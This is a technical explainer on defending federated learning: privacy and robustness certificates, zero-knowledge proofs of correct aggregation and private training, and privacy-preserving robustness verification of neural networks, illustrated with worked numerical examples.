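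That is 2% of the clients on a very easy task, whereas FLCert certified most predictions on all ten digits with 10% of clients malicious. The privacy certificate has the advantage that it covers any training method with the stated $\varepsilon$ and does not require dividing the clients into groups.

The averages $p_A$ and $p_B$ are hard to estimate without weakening privacy. Xie and colleagues estimated them by training 1,000 models on the same data. By simple accounting, this multiplies the privacy loss $\varepsilon$ by 1,000, from 0.63 to 630. An operator who trains only one model keeps the privacy guarantee but cannot estimate the averages with much confidence.

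A trusted server must also clip the updates and add the noise, since a malicious client will not limit its own updates. In Gboard's older system, the phones did the clipping, so a phone with altered software might have skipped it. Skipping it would not have weakened the privacy of honest phones, but it would have invalidated any robustness certificate based on the same $\varepsilon$.

In Google's 2026 system, the training program clips updates inside protected hardware, so a hostile phone cannot alter the clipping. But the English model's $\varepsilon$ of about 4.7 is too large for a useful certificate. The certificate could rule out one added malicious phone changing the model's top word only if that word were about 12,000 times as likely as the next, and few word predictions are that certain. One phone among thousands probably has very little influence in practice, but this argument cannot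 prove it.

### Privacy as an obstacle to filtering

Robust aggregation requires comparing individual updates, which secure aggregation hides from the server. If the server in the first example receives only the total, −91, it cannot tell whether one client sent −100 or all ten sent −9.1.

Clients or servers can compare updates while they are encrypted, but this takes a lot of computation. Lesaignoux and colleagues explain that sorting and comparing must follow the same steps whatever the data, because otherwise the steps would reveal information about the data. They chose to prove that the server applied its filter correctly and did not try to keep updates private from it, so their server sees every update.

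Kasyap and colleagues divide the work among several servers and keep the updates private as long as at least one server is honest. Clients multiply their encrypted values by a shared secret number, which preserves the values' relative order. The servers then decrypt some of the results and compare them, which is much faster than comparing encrypted values. The system can run Krum and the trimmed mean this way.

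However, multiplying every value by the same number preserves the ratios between them, and the simplest gradient inversion attack needs only a ratio. The privacy of such a scheme therefore depends on which values the servers decrypt.

Differential privacy can make poisoned updates harder to detect when clients add the noise themselves. If each client in the first example adds noise with a standard deviation of 100, a value of −100 no longer stands out. *Giskard* (2026) measured this effect in a system with 11,850 participants, 24% of them malicious. Under the FoE attack with an $\varepsilon$ of 100, accuracy was 10% with local noise followed by the median, and 16% with local noise and a stronger robust rule. Giskard's own method, which adds a smaller amount of noise to the total without a trusted server, reached 63%. An $\varepsilon$ of 100 is a very weak guarantee, so even weak local privacy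 can severely damage a robust filter.

If the server adds the noise after filtering, it has to recalculate how much to add. Suppose five of nine clients send 0 and four send 10. If one client changes from 0 to 10, the median jumps from 0 to 10, while the mean rises by only about 1.1. Enough noise to hide one client's effect on the mean would be far too little for the median. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) likewise argues that designers cannot combine the two protections without tradeoffs, and works out privacy accounting for the trimmed mean.

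### The trilemma

Allouah and colleagues prove that some of this conflict is unavoidable. They consider $n$ clients with $m$ records each, up to $f$ malicious clients, and a model with $d$ weights. The server is honest-but-curious, so everything a client sends must already be differentially private. The guarantee protects single records, unlike Gboard's, which covers everything on a device. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the error is then at least

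$$\frac{d}{n(\varepsilon m)^2} + \frac{f}{n(\varepsilon m)^2} + \frac{f G^2}{n} .$$

| Part of the error | Cause | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| $d / (n(\varepsilon m)^2)$ | Privacy alone | More clients, more records each, or weaker privacy |
| $f / (n(\varepsilon m)^2)$ | Privacy and robustness together | A smaller share of attackers, more records each, or weaker privacy |
| $f G^2 / n$ | Robustness alone | A smaller share of attackers or more similar clients |

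Requiring both privacy and robustness reduces accuracy further because the server cannot tell which clients are honest. Its output must therefore be accurate for every group of $n-f$ clients that could be the honest ones, including groups in which a few clients hold unusual data. This requires the output to depend fairly closely on each client's data, but privacy limits that dependence.

Suppose ten hospitals, one of them malicious, each hold 1,000 records and train a model with 100 weights, with $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $G = 1$. The error from privacy alone is 0.025, the joint error from privacy and robustness is 0.00025, and the error from differing data is 0.1. The conflict between privacy and robustness, which gives the trilemma its name, therefore contributes the least. The joint error is always $f/d$ times the error from privacy alone, where $f$ is the number of attackers and $d$ the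 number of weights, so it is negligible for a model with a million weights and a hundred attackers.

That conclusion depends on the aggregation rule. Allouah and colleagues reach the bound with SMEA, but for the coordinate-wise median, the best guarantee they know has an error term for combining privacy and robustness that is $d$ times larger. SMEA is impractical at scale because the server has to examine every set of $n-f$ clients. With 10 malicious clients among 100, there are about 17 trillion such sets.

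The theorem also has restrictive assumptions. The lower bound is for estimating an average, a simpler task than training a neural network. *Balancing Privacy, Robustness, and Efficiency in Machine Learning* (2023) defends this choice on the grounds that many training methods, including gradient descent, reduce to estimating averages under standard assumptions. The full bound also requires very strong privacy, with $\varepsilon$ at most about 0.021 for the ten hospitals, although the joint privacy-robustness term alone holds for any $\varepsilon$ below 1. The matching guarantee for SMEA assumes gradients of limited size and a loss with a single lowest point, which neural networks generally do not have.

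Later papers relax some of these conditions. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) removes the limit on gradient size by using a different form of clipping. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) studies privacy for whole clients, where earlier work had left the best possible error unknown. Neither paper removes the conflict. *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (2026) also finds an unavoidable error when clients add their own noise and the server uses a robust rule.

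Trusting the server with the raw updates makes a bigger difference, because it can then filter them first and add noise once at the end. According to *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (2025), methods for estimating averages in this setting come close to the best possible error and largely avoid the three-way trade-off. Allouah and colleagues cite work from 2022 showing that privacy and robustness can help each other here, which fits the group-privacy argument.

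Protected hardware could offer a similar arrangement without requiring clients to trust the server's operator. The program inside could compare individual contributions, discard suspicious ones and release only a noisy result. Privacy would then depend on the hardware, which has the weaknesses that TEE.fail exposed. Even a fully trusted program still cannot distinguish an attacker from an honest client with unusual data, such as a children's hospital, by its update alone.

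## Zero-knowledge proofs that participants followed the rules

A robust aggregation rule protects the model only if the server applies it. A dishonest server could drop a rival hospital's update, keep an attacker's, or publish a model it made up. The hospitals could catch this by redoing the calculation, but they would need one another's updates, and those updates can expose patient records.

In September 2026, Lesaignoux and colleagues described a protocol in which the server proves that it excluded the outlying updates and correctly averaged the rest. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the updates. The protocol uses commitments, which fix secret numbers so that nobody can change them later, and zero-knowledge proofs about those numbers.

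### Commitments

A commitment works like a sealed envelope. To commit to a number $v$, a client picks a random number $o$, called the opening, and publishes

$$C = vG + oH .$$

Here $G$ and $H$ are public points on an elliptic curve, which has its own rule for adding points. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but nobody knows a feasible way to recover the number from the result. The client can later open the commitment, called a Pedersen commitment, by revealing $v$ and $o$.

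A toy version uses numbers that wrap around at 101, with $G = 2$ and $H = 7$. To commit to 5 with an opening of 30, the client computes $10 + 210 = 220$, which wraps around to 18, and publishes 18. An observer learns nothing about the committed value from this, because 6 with an opening of 73 also gives 18, and every other value has an opening that gives 18 too.

In the toy version, the client could find 73 by simple division and later claim it had committed to 6. On an elliptic curve, the second opening still exists, but finding it requires working out which multiple of $G$ equals $H$, which is infeasible.

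The random opening is essential. Without it, anyone could compute $vG$ for every plausible $v$ and see which one matched.

Commitments can also be added. The sum of a commitment to 5 and a commitment to 4 is a commitment to 9, so a verifier can total the clients' numbers without opening any of the individual commitments.

### A simple range proof

Suppose a client has committed to 5 and wants to prove only that its number lies between 0 and 7. It writes 5 in binary as 101 and commits to each digit separately, choosing the openings so that

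$$C = 4C_2 + 2C_1 + C_0 .$$

Anyone can check this equation. The client must also prove that each digit is 0 or 1, because otherwise it could use 1,000 as the last digit.

A commitment to 0 is simply $oH$, so the client can prove that a digit is 0 by proving that it knows $o$:

1. The client picks a random number $k$ and sends $K = kH$.
2. The verifier replies with a random challenge $e$.
3. The client sends $s = k + eo$, and the verifier checks that $sH = K + eC$.

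A client that doesn't know $o$ can prepare for only one challenge, because it could calculate $o$ from correct answers to two different challenges with the same $K$. The verifier doesn't learn $o$, because the random $k$ masks it.

To prove that a digit is 0 or 1 without revealing which, the client runs this proof for $C$ and $C - G$ at the same time. The two challenges must add up to $e$, so the client can choose one in advance and fake that half, but must answer the other honestly. The verifier cannot tell which half the client faked.

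In practice, the client replaces the verifier's random challenge with a hash of the messages so far, so it can publish a proof that anyone can check later.

Range proofs also make it possible to compare numbers. In arithmetic that wraps around at 101, 100 behaves like −1, so "greater than zero" has no clear meaning without a limit on the range. To prove that $x$ is at least $y$, the prover shows that $x - y$ lies between 0 and a limit too small for wrapping to matter.

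### How the server proves that it filtered the updates

Lesaignoux and colleagues designed their protocol for organisations such as hospitals. The server may break any rule, and up to half the clients may be malicious.

Each client scales its update to a standard length, rounds the numbers to integers, and commits to every number and to the original length. It signs these commitments and posts them on a public board that nobody can erase. It also sends the server the update itself, with the openings. The server then takes four steps:

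1. It adds up the scaled updates to get a reference direction.
2. It computes each update's cosine similarity to the reference, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for the opposite direction.
3. It keeps the updates whose similarity reaches a public threshold.
4. It restores those updates to their original lengths and averages them.

Suppose the scaled updates are $(0.8, 0.6)$ from client A, $(0.6, 0.8)$ from B, $(0.8, 0.6)$ from C and $(-0.6, -0.8)$ from D. They add up to $(1.6, 1.2)$, which has length 2. Their cosine similarities to this sum are 1, 0.96, 1 and −0.96, so with a threshold of 0.9 the server drops D.

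Cosine similarity involves division and a square root, which are awkward to prove in zero knowledge. The protocol avoids both by squaring. For an update $u$ of length 1, a reference $r$ and a threshold $\tau$, the server proves whether

$$(r \cdot u)^2 - \tau^2 \lVert r \rVert^2 \ge 0 \quad \text{and} \quad r \cdot u \ge 0 .$$

For B, the first expression is $1.92^2 - 0.81 \times 4 \approx 0.45$, so B passes. D also gets 0.45, because squaring removes the minus sign, but it fails the second condition because its value there is −1.92. Range proofs establish both conditions.

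For each client, the server commits to a 1 if it kept the update and a 0 if it dropped it, and proves that this choice matches the conditions. It then multiplies each update by its 1 or 0 before adding them up, so dropped updates contribute nothing. Verifiers don't learn which clients were dropped or how many. The server hides this because attackers who knew the result could adjust their updates until they just passed.

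The verifier assembles the list of updates from the signed commitments on the board, so the server cannot leave one out undetected. An optional extension replaces the plain average with a weighted one, in which an update with similarity $c$ has weight $1/(1-c)$. An update with a similarity of 0.99 counts ten times as much as one with 0.90.

The security theorem, which has a pen-and-paper proof, states that any efficient server has only a negligible probability of getting a wrong result accepted. It assumes that the signatures are unforgeable, that each client submits only once per round, and that the board gives everyone the same final list. The numbers must also be small enough never to wrap around. With about 1,000 clients, a million weights and a 256-bit curve, that leaves room for 24 binary places.

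### Accuracy and cost

Rules that are easy to prove could be worse at stopping attackers. To test this, Lesaignoux and colleagues trained models on handwritten characters, artificial tables and tweets. They used 20 to 50 clients, of which 10% to 40% were malicious, and six kinds of attack.

They report an average accuracy loss below 4%, or exactly 2.7 percentage points, compared with ordinary training without attackers. The median lost 2.8 points and Krum 4.1, even though Krum was given the true number of attackers. Their own earlier filter, which is impractical to prove, lost only 1.8, so the restriction to provable steps reduced accuracy slightly on average. The reduction was larger in one test on tweets, where 40% of clients used an attack called STATOPT and accuracy was about 75%, compared with 79% for the median. The tests used a fixed threshold and a plain average, and none of the attacks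 planted a backdoor.

In a prototype, the server made the proofs, and a verifier checked them, within minutes. The proofs took up hundreds of megabytes. For larger systems, the paper gives estimates for one round of training on a cloud server:

| Clients | Weights in the model | Time to make the proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,000 | 1.8 minutes | 9 seconds |
| 100 | 1 million | 2.5 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
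| 1,000 | 100,000 | 6 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 30 minutes | 14 minutes |

The 2.5-minute figure looks too low, because the paper's own operation count grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. At 30 minutes per round, proving 30 rounds would take about 15 hours. That is tolerable for hospitals that spend months collecting scans, but not for a phone keyboard that trains for thousands of rounds.

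These times also assume that the server does not help a client submit a wrongly scaled update. Removing that assumption requires a proof from every client, and checking those proofs would add about 28 minutes per round in the largest case.

### What the filter lets through

Because the server sees every update in plaintext, the proof protects hospitals from a server that miscalculates, but not from one that is curious.

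The filter also checks an update's direction and ignores its length. Suppose B is malicious and makes its update 1,000 times longer. Its similarity is still 0.96, so the server keeps it and restores its full length. If all three original updates had length 1, the average of A, B and C would jump from about $(0.73, 0.67)$ to $(201, 267)$. The protocol limits length only to stop numbers from wrapping around, and the experiments did not include this attack. The proof would still be valid because the server followed the declared rule.

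If D were an honest outlier, such as a children's hospital, the server would drop its update and prove that it had done so correctly. The hospital could not learn of the rejection from the proof, because the protocol hides rejections even from the clients concerned. Hiding rejections makes sense against attackers, but an honest hospital could contribute for months without learning that its patients' data had no effect on the model.

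### Seven claims that a system can prove

Participants might want to check more than the server's calculation. In their 2026 survey, Rizzini and colleagues list seven claims, four about clients and three about the server. They count how many of 13 systems address each claim. They also rate how easy each one is to implement, though they call this rating subjective.

| Claim | Systems (of 13) | Ease (5 is easiest) |
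|---|---|---|
| The client uses a fixed, registered dataset | 2 | 4 |
| The client trained by the declared rule | 6 | 1 |
| The update stays within declared limits | 5 | 3 |
| The client is not reusing an old submission | 1 | 5 |
| The server admitted exactly the updates that passed the checks | 2 | 4.5 |
| The server combined them correctly | 10 | 2 |
| The server showed everyone the same result | 3 | 5 |

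The protocol from Lesaignoux and colleagues, which is not among the 13, would cover all three server claims and, through its signatures, the claim about reuse. It proves nothing about how clients trained or what data they used.

Correct local training is the hardest claim to prove because proof systems work best with additions and multiplications of integers. Deciding whether a ReLU neuron fires is a comparison, so it needs something like a range proof for every neuron, example and step. Rizzini and colleagues cite proof times of 6 to 22 minutes for a single training step on mid-sized image networks. At that rate, a FedAvg client that takes 240 steps between messages would need one to nearly four days to prove one round.

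The count of six makes local training look more provable than it is. Four of the six systems rely on protected hardware, and one of those four protects only the network's last layers. The two that use zero-knowledge proofs handle tiny models. One of them trained a network on measurements of 75 flowers and had to divide the work into 90,000 separately proved pieces.

Proving one of these claims also does not prove the others. A client can skip training and make up an update that stays within the limits. A proof of correct training means little if the client can swap in a different dataset each round. None of the 13 systems fully stops one attacker from registering many clients, each with valid proofs.

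### ACORN: limits on hidden updates

Proving that an update stays within limits takes much less work than proving how the client computed it. ACORN, a system that Bell, Gascón and colleagues published in 2023, adds proofs of these limits to secure aggregation, so the server can reject an oversized update without being able to read it.

In the scheme Rizzini and colleagues describe, each client sends its masked update with three zero-knowledge proofs. These show that the client applied the mask correctly, that every number is in the allowed range, and that the update meets any further conditions, such as a maximum overall length. If the maximum length is 5, for example, an update of $(3, 4)$ passes because $3^2 + 4^2 = 25 = 5^2$. The server learns that the length is at most 5 but not the exact length.

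For ResNet-20, a small image network, a client needed about 76 seconds to make its proofs, and the server needed 0.29 seconds to check them. With 500 clients, checking would take about two and a half minutes per round. The proofs added only 2 kilobytes to each client's message. In 2017, such proofs were still too resource-intensive to add to secure aggregation.

A limit like this would stop the update that is 1,000 times too long, but not attackers who stay within the normal spread of honest values, because the server still cannot compare the updates with one another. The limit also has to be loose enough to accept updates from honest clients with unusual data.

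### PRoVeFL: privacy, robustness and verifiability together

PRoVeFL, the multi-server system from Kasyap and colleagues, compares encrypted updates by decrypting only masked results. Clients also publish commitments to their updates so that the servers can check one another's work. When one server announces the masked difference between two clients' numbers, another server checks it against the difference between the clients' commitments. If the check fails, an honest server withholds its part of the decryption key and the round stops.

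With 200 clients, 500,000 weights and a simple size limit, the system took less than a second of computing time per client and about 3.5 seconds per server. Krum is more demanding because it compares every pair of clients. With 200 clients and only 100,000 weights, it required 26 gigabytes of communication.

However, the commitments have no random opening. A client commits to each number $u$ by publishing $uG$, where everyone knows $G$. Kasyap and colleagues rely on the difficulty of working backwards from $uG$ to $u$, but this is difficult only when $u$ has too many possible values to try. If each number has 24 binary digits, there are about 17 million possibilities. An attacker could compute $uG$ for all of them once, then look up every client's weights. None of the protocol's listed steps prevents this, so PRoVeFL's privacy looks doubtful in its current form, however strong the encryption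 is.

Random openings would fix the commitments, but the servers' checks would also have to change. In this system, the part that provides verifiability undermines privacy, which shows how hard it is to get all three properties at once.

### Proofs of differentially private training

A company that promises differential privacy may leave out the noise on purpose to get a better model. It may also do so by accident. Ge and colleagues cite, for example, a 2026 audit that found one component of Apple's framework running with differential privacy switched off. A proof about the actual training run would detect the missing noise in either case.

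Proving that noise is random is difficult because a company can calculate it correctly from a seed that it chose to suit itself. For example, it could try a thousand random seeds and keep the one that harmed accuracy least. One remedy is for the company to commit to a seed before the auditor sends a second one. The company then generates the noise from both seeds combined and proves that it did so. Neither side can choose the combined seed alone.

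Confidential-DPproof uses zero-knowledge proofs designed for this kind of training. They let a company certify that it trained with differential privacy without showing the auditor the data or using trusted hardware. Unlike an attack-based audit, such a certificate can set an upper limit on the leakage from the run that produced the model.

The obstacle is computing time. According to Ge and colleagues, zero-knowledge proofs can make training more than 1,000 times slower, even for models with 10 million weights, the size of the largest keyboard model that Google had trained in its 2026 system. At 1,000 times slower, an hour of training would take about six weeks.

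### Spot checks by protected hardware

Ge and colleagues propose checking a random sample of the steps instead of proving all of them. They consider a single company that trains on its own servers and has to satisfy a regulator, so their system is not federated. Ordinary graphics processors do the heavy work, and a TEE in the main processor supervises them:

1. The graphics processor computes and clips the gradients for a batch, and sends their average to the TEE.
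2. The TEE secretly decides, with a probability of 10%, whether to recompute that average itself.
3. The TEE releases the random seed for the noise. Because the gradient is already fixed, the company cannot adjust it to cancel the noise.
4. Both sides add the noise and update their copies of the model.

The recomputation runs in the background while training continues. If every check succeeds, the TEE issues a signed certificate at the end.

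Checking 10% of the training steps added 4.4 to 14.9% to the time needed to fine-tune versions of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, two older language models. Running everything inside the trusted execution environment took 8 to 9 times as long as ordinary training. Checks on an image model slowed training more, so the researchers checked only 2% or 5% of its steps, which added 13% and 31% respectively.

If the company cheats on $M$ steps, a 10% checking rate catches it with probability $1 - 0.9^M$. This probability is 99.5% for 50 steps but only 41% for five. For the image model, a 2% checking rate would catch a company that cheated on 50 steps only 64% of the time.

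Because of rounding, the two processors never get exactly the same answer, so the TEE has to tolerate small differences, and a company could also hide small manipulations among them. To limit this, the TEE keeps a running total of the differences and stops the training if the total grows too large. For GPT-2, the probability that manipulations that go undetected this way add up to more than 9.5 times the clipping limit is at most 5%.

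### How much harm rare cheating can do

The case for tolerating fewer than 50 dishonest steps rests partly on experiments by Ge and colleagues, who tried three ways of steering a private model towards a non-private one. At an $\varepsilon$ of 2, cheating on 50 steps improved results by less than one point on five of six tasks and by about 2.3 points on the sixth. Membership inference attacks worked no better on the manipulated models than on honest ones. The researchers conclude that a company interested in accuracy has little reason to cheat on so few steps.

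Their own theorem shows how much worse a different kind of cheating could be. If the company cheats on $M$ of $T$ steps with a dataset of $N$ records, $\varepsilon$ can grow in the worst case by a factor of about

$$\sqrt{1 + \frac{M}{T}\left(4N^2 - 1\right)} .$$

With 1,000 records and 1% of the steps corrupted, that is a factor of 200. This would require the company to use the corrupted steps to imprint one person's data on the model, which would not make the model more accurate. The argument from incentives is therefore reasonable for a company that wants a better product, but it gives no protection against an employee who wants to smuggle out someone's record.

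Cheating on more steps can raise accuracy further, as when 120 dishonest steps took the image model from 72% to 85% with an $\varepsilon$ of 8. A 5% checking rate would miss all 120 in about 0.2% of runs, but a 2% rate would miss them all in about 9%.

The certificate also depends on the TEE, and the company being inspected has physical access to it, as Google does in its own data centres. Google could not add this design to its keyboard system as it stands to train larger models, because the unprotected graphics processors hold the training data in readable form. That is acceptable for a company that already has the data, but it would defeat the purpose of encrypting people's typing.

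A 2024 system described in the survey by Rizzini and colleagues spot-checks federated clients. The server's TEE repeats randomly chosen parts of each client's training and compares the results. Clients must upload their training data in encrypted form for this, so the data no longer stays with them.

### Correct computation on bad data

Every proof of training starts from data that someone has committed to. Suppose a hospital relabels 500 malignant tumours as benign, commits to the altered records, and trains on them as the rules require. It can still truthfully prove that it used the registered dataset, followed the declared procedure and stayed within the limits.

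The commitment does prevent the hospital from switching to cleaner data when an investigator arrives. An investigator with legal access could ask the hospital to open the commitment, then compare the labels with the original pathology reports. A person has to discover that the labels are false, but the commitment then helps show who supplied them.

Proofs about consent have the same weakness. A client can prove that a certain record is absent from its committed data, which is useful when a patient has withdrawn permission. But the proof shows only that no committed record is identical to that one, so a copy with one digit changed would pass, although it contains nearly all the same information about the patient. Calculations on the records also can't establish that the hospital was entitled to collect them.

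The declared rule needs scrutiny too. Even if a server proves that it took a plain average, one malicious client could still have replaced the model. Before anything can be proved, the participants have to choose a length limit, a similarity threshold or a value of $\varepsilon$, which means judging which attacks to expect and which honest participants the rule might exclude.

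## Verifying the finished network

Anyone who has the finished network's weights can study the network directly, even if a hospital trained on falsified records. A doctor might want proof that a small measurement error cannot change a patient's diagnosis. Such a proof normally requires both the network's weights and the patient's record, but the developer may refuse to share the weights and the hospital may refuse to share the record.

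*Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) presents SecureCROWN, a protocol that computes the proof while each side keeps its data secret. The protocol adapts CROWN, an existing verification method that refines simple interval arithmetic.

### Interval bounds

Suppose a small network takes two measurements, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and computes

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \qquad s = h_1 - 3h_2 - 1 .$$

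The network predicts illness if the score $s$ is positive. A patient's measurements are 1.0 and 0.3, and each could be wrong by up to 0.1. So $x_1$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and $x_2$ between 0.2 and 0.4.

The smallest value of $2x_1 - x_2$ is $1.8 - 0.4 = 1.4$, and the largest is $2.2 - 0.2 = 2.0$. Both are positive, so $h_1$ lies between 1.4 and 2.0. The largest value of $x_2 - x_1$ is $0.4 - 0.9 = -0.5$, so $h_2$ is always 0. The score therefore lies between 0.4 and 1.0, and no error of this size can change the diagnosis. Testing inputs one at a time could not prove this, because there are infinitely many of them.

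### How CROWN tightens the bounds

Interval arithmetic doesn't account for neurons sharing inputs. Suppose the second neuron were instead $h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and the score were $s = h_1 - h_2 - 0.7$. Then $h_2$ would lie between 0.5 and 0.9, and interval arithmetic would put the score between $-0.2$ and 0.8. That range includes negative values, so it doesn't prove that the score is positive. But a score of $-0.2$ would require $x_1$ to be 0.9 in the first neuron and 1.1 in the second, which is impossible.

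CROWN avoids this by keeping track of formulas. Both neurons always have positive inputs here, so ReLU changes nothing and the score simplifies to

$$s = (2x_1 - x_2) - (x_1 - x_2) - 0.7 = x_1 - 0.7 .$$

It therefore lies between 0.2 and 0.4, and the diagnosis is safe after all.

The difficult neurons are those whose input $z$ can be positive or negative. If $z$ lies between $-1$ and 3, the version of CROWN that Song and colleagues use bounds $\text{ReLU}(z)$ between two parallel lines, $0.75z$ and $0.75z + 0.75$. Their slope is the upper limit of the range divided by its width, or 3/4. The method can then treat the neuron as a straight line with an uncertainty of 0.75.

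Working backwards from the score, CROWN replaces each neuron with such lines until it has a bound in terms of the inputs alone, $s \ge a \cdot x + c$. If each input can differ from its recorded value $x_0$ by up to $r$, the score is at least

$$a \cdot x_0 + c - r \sum_i |a_i| .$$

If this number is positive, the prediction is certified. If it is negative, the result is "unknown", because the uncertainty from the difficult neurons may have made the bound too pessimistic.

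### Exact verification and the size of networks

An exact verifier can split each difficult neuron into two cases, positive input and negative input. Within any combination of cases the network is linear and easy to check, but 50 difficult neurons can produce about $10^{15}$ combinations.

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the problem is NP-hard. A method that was fast for every network would also quickly solve many logic puzzles that nobody knows how to solve quickly, because ReLU networks can encode those puzzles. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are each 0 or 1, then $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - a - b - c)$ is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. A network can add up many conditions like this, and extra neurons can penalise inputs between 0 and 1. The puzzle then has a solution exactly when the network's score can reach a certain value.

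In *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues distinguish complete methods, which give precise answers but scale badly, from incomplete ones, which handle larger networks but raise false alarms. The best tools combine the two. For example, α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 verification competition, uses bounds like CROWN's to rule out many cases at once and splits neurons only where the bounds are too loose.

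*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists test networks ranging from about 100 weights to 138 million. The largest, VGG-16, classifies photographs. The tools did not necessarily prove every property they were given for it, and some of those properties involved changes to only a single pixel. In the main track, the networks for two sets of small photographs, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, had 2.5 to 3.8 million weights. Two image transformers in another track had only about 70,000 each, because their designers had made them shallow and narrow so that the tools might be able to verify them.

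*VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) announced a seventh competition for July 2026, but a limited search found no published results. Google's 10-million-weight keyboard model is within the range of network sizes in the 2025 competition, but large language models, with hundreds of billions of weights, are far above it.

### SecureCROWN

In SecureCROWN, the model owner supplies the weights, and the data owner supplies the patient's record, the permitted error and the two classes to compare. Both know the network's layout. They split every secret number into two random-looking shares that add up to it, and each party holds one share. As with the masks in secure aggregation, a single share reveals nothing about the number.

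To add two secret numbers, each party simply adds its own shares. Multiplication needs help from a third party, the dealer, who prepares random numbers $a$ and $b$ and their product $c$, and distributes shares of all three. To multiply $x$ by $y$, the parties reveal only $x - a$ and $y - b$, which look random, and use

$$xy = c + (y-b)\,a + (x-a)\,b + (x-a)(y-b).$$

With $x = 5$, $y = 7$, $a = 3$ and $b = 4$, this gives $12 + 9 + 8 + 6 = 35$. Each party can compute its share of the answer without learning $x$ or $y$.

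CROWN chooses different lines for a neuron depending on whether its input is always positive, always negative or uncertain. Because the steps of a secret computation must not depend on the data, Song and colleagues use one formula for the slope. For a neuron whose input lies between $l$ and $u$, it is

$$\frac{\text{ReLU}(u)}{\text{ReLU}(u) + \text{ReLU}(-l) + 0.0001} .$$

This is about 0.75 for the range from $-1$ to 3, about 1 for a neuron that is always active, and 0 for a neuron that is never active. The small constant prevents division by zero.

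Song and colleagues tested eight fully connected networks that classify handwritten digits or small photographs. The smallest had two layers of 20 neurons, and the largest had ten layers of 200, with just under a million weights. SecureCROWN gave the same verdict as ordinary CROWN in every case. Each check took between 0.1 and 200.5 seconds, depending on the network and the connection. Every check also needs fresh random data, which the dealer prepares in advance. For the largest network, the dealer had to prepare 31 gigabytes, and the parties exchanged about 600 megabytes per check.

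SecureCROWN gives the same verdicts as CROWN, so it has the same weaknesses. When every pixel of a digit could change by 10% of the brightness range, the result was "unknown" for every image on all five digit networks. For the largest photograph network, CROWN certified 28 of 52 images against changes of 0.1%, about a quarter of the smallest brightness step in an ordinary image file.

The security proof assumes that both parties follow the protocol and that the dealer colludes with neither. In a test with general-purpose software, Song and colleagues found that defending against cheating tripled the running time and increased the data exchanged almost ninefold.

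Even that defence would not stop a developer from submitting a more robust network than the one it sells. The developer could commit to the weights in advance, as clients commit to their updates in the zero-knowledge protocols, but someone would still have to check that the hospital received the committed network.

The data owner learns the exact bound as well as the verdict. If it sets the permitted error close to zero, the bound nearly equals the difference between the two classes' scores. The data owner could therefore collect these differences through repeated checks and try to copy the model. The security theorem allows this because it guarantees secrecy only for what the bound does not reveal.

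### Screening models during federated training

A robustness certificate is valid regardless of how the network was trained, but it covers only one version of the model, and federated learning changes the model every round. Malicious clients may also try to make a fragile model look robust.

*Certified Federated Adversarial Training* (Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues, 2021) studied this problem for adversarial training, in which clients train on inputs altered to fool the model. The simulation had 500 clients, 175 of them malicious, and chose five clients at random each round. The server combined updates by taking the median, which tolerates two malicious clients out of five. But in about 23% of rounds, three or more would be malicious and could replace the model.

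One attack substituted a model trained by defensive distillation, which makes the model's gradients nearly useless to an ordinary attacker. Standard tests therefore fail to find harmful inputs, but whoever planted the model knows how to undo the effect. Another attack planted a backdoor triggered by faint stripes.

The server's defence was to certify the new model on images it had set aside. It used abstract interpretation, which pushes a whole set of inputs through the network at once, as interval arithmetic does. The sets here were zonotopes, shapes that keep track of shared inputs and so give tighter bounds than separate intervals. For handwritten digits, the results were:

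| Model | Accuracy under a standard attack (changes up to 0.25) | Certified accuracy (changes up to 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Honestly trained | 92.0% | 91.4% |
| Distilled by attackers | 95.2% | 0% |
| Backdoored | 94.1% | 0% |

When tested only with the standard attack, both sabotaged models looked better than the honest one. Certification exposed them immediately. But for changes of up to 0.25, certified accuracy was zero even for the honest model, so the server had to compare the average certified loss, a less strict measure.

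The server certifies the combined model, so this check does not need to see individual updates and could work alongside secure aggregation. But certification is slow, so the server checked only 1,000 images in the digit experiment and 100 in the photograph experiment. An attacker who knows which images are checked can train a model that passes on them but is fragile on all others. Zizzo and colleagues found that this attack failed on photographs, where the attacker could not produce a working model, and they conclude that the defence can preserve robustness even against such an attacker.

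A patient attacker could reduce the model's accuracy gradually. The server accepts a model that keeps at least 90% of the previous round's accuracy, so seven successive losses of 10% would cut accuracy by more than half. Zizzo and colleagues, however, assume that attackers join at random and cannot coordinate over many rounds.

Later federated certificates, such as FLCert's, which is based on a vote among separate models, limit how much malicious clients can affect a prediction. They do not show that the prediction would stay the same after a small change to the input.

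### Why a privacy check needs other networks

A robust network can still have memorised a patient's record. Suppose a network trained with an unusual patient's record predicts "ill" for that record and all inputs near it, while the same network trained without the record would predict "healthy" for all of them. Both networks are robust in that region. But someone who knows the patient's measurements and can estimate the second network's prediction can infer from the answer "ill" that the patient was in the training data.

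Privacy depends on what would have happened without the patient's record, which the released network alone cannot show. *Verification of Neural Networks' Local Differential Classification Privacy* (Reshef, Kabaha et al., 2023) therefore defines a property that also covers networks trained without one of the records, called local differential classification privacy (LDCP). A network has LDCP around an input if it gives every input in a chosen neighbourhood the same label, and if every network trained with one record left out gives them that label too. All the networks are trained with the same random seed, so any difference between them comes from the missing record.

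For a dataset of US census records, that means checking 32,562 networks. Training them all took about 45 hours on one graphics processor for the smallest network design, and verifying a single neighbourhood took another 2.7 hours.

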